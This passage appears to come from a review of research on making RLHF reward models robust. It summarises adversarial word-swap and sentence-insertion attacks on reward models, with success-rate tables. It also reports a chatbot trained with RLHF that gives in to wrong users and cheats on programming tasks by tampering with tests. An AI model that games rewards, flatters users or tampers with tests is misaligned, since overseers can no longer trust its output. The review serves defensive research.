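Formenti and colleagues also trained two language models to produce comparisons with high disagreement. High-disagreement errors rose from 4.4 to 9.6 percent of comparisons, but the total error rate fell from 34.3 to 19.4 percent because other errors became less common. The researchers have not yet shown that correcting these high-disagreement errors makes a preference model more robust.

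### Protection against one attack and not another

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested how well adversarial training protects a reward model against attacks not used in that training. The tests started with 100 prompts on which the reward model ranked the answers correctly. Three attacks edited rejected answers to make them outscore the preferred one, and a fourth inserted an irrelevant sentence into the preferred answer to raise its score. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

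| Adversarial training | Typing errors and word shuffling | Word swaps guided by the gradient | Word swaps that fit the context | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| On irrelevant sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| On several kinds together | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training nearly eliminated the irrelevant-sentence attack when the data included it and barely affected it otherwise. Word swaps that fit the context succeeded 97 percent of the time even against the best reward model. The high success rates are partly due to the attacker being allowed up to 512 steps, and the combined training did raise the average number of steps for these swaps from 49 to 83. The remaining weakness still matters because replacing one plausible word with another can turn safe drug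 advice into lethal advice.

Tamber and colleagues point out that the Adv-RM study did not test its reward models against standard attacks like these. The study's own attack stopped working after two rounds, but a different search might still succeed.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, ran Adv-RM on failures with more practical importance. They measured how often a chatbot gave in to a user who was wrong, and how often it cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the tests. Their own method trains a language model to exploit the reward model and a classifier, the auditor, to detect this from the reward model's internal activations. During RLHF, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

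| Training | Gave in to the user | Cheated on programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the exploits that Beigi and colleagues found | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM helped considerably, which is useful independent evidence for the method, but the chatbot still cheated nearly ten times as often as before RLHF. Beigi and colleagues think that looking for disagreement between the two reward models fails here because both learned the same biases from their data. They also describe retraining as a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around. Both explanations are plausible. However, the comparison comes from researchers with a competing method, and the failures were common enough to notice without a special search.

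Someone who has found a reward model's errors can also use them to edit the model directly instead of retraining it. *HARVE* (2026) presents a set of 1,203 pairs of good and exploitative answers, then uses a few such pairs to edit the final layer of a reward model so that it responds less to features of exploitation. Across eight reward models, this worked better than further training. Like retraining, it needs examples of the failure, so it wouldn't correct an error that nobody had found.

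Pathmanathan and Huang are similarly cautious about REFORM. Their method finds errors without explaining them, and it can't generate every possible failure in text, so they don't claim that it makes a reward model robust in general. They suggest that strong guarantees would require working with a model's internal representations instead.

### What changes when the score is right

These methods repair judging failures, but only for answers similar to those the search finds. If a search finds the lethal drug advice and retraining corrects its score, sampling that advice during RLHF makes it rarer instead of more common.

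Correcting the reward model doesn't make the policy sample the advice more often, nor does it give that advice more weight in the average reward, so the sampling and averaging failures remain.

A corrected reward model would be more useful combined with RePULSe, which uses a second model to find answers with low rewards. Because the corrected reward model would give the lethal advice a low reward, the second model could learn to produce it, and the policy could be trained against it many times.
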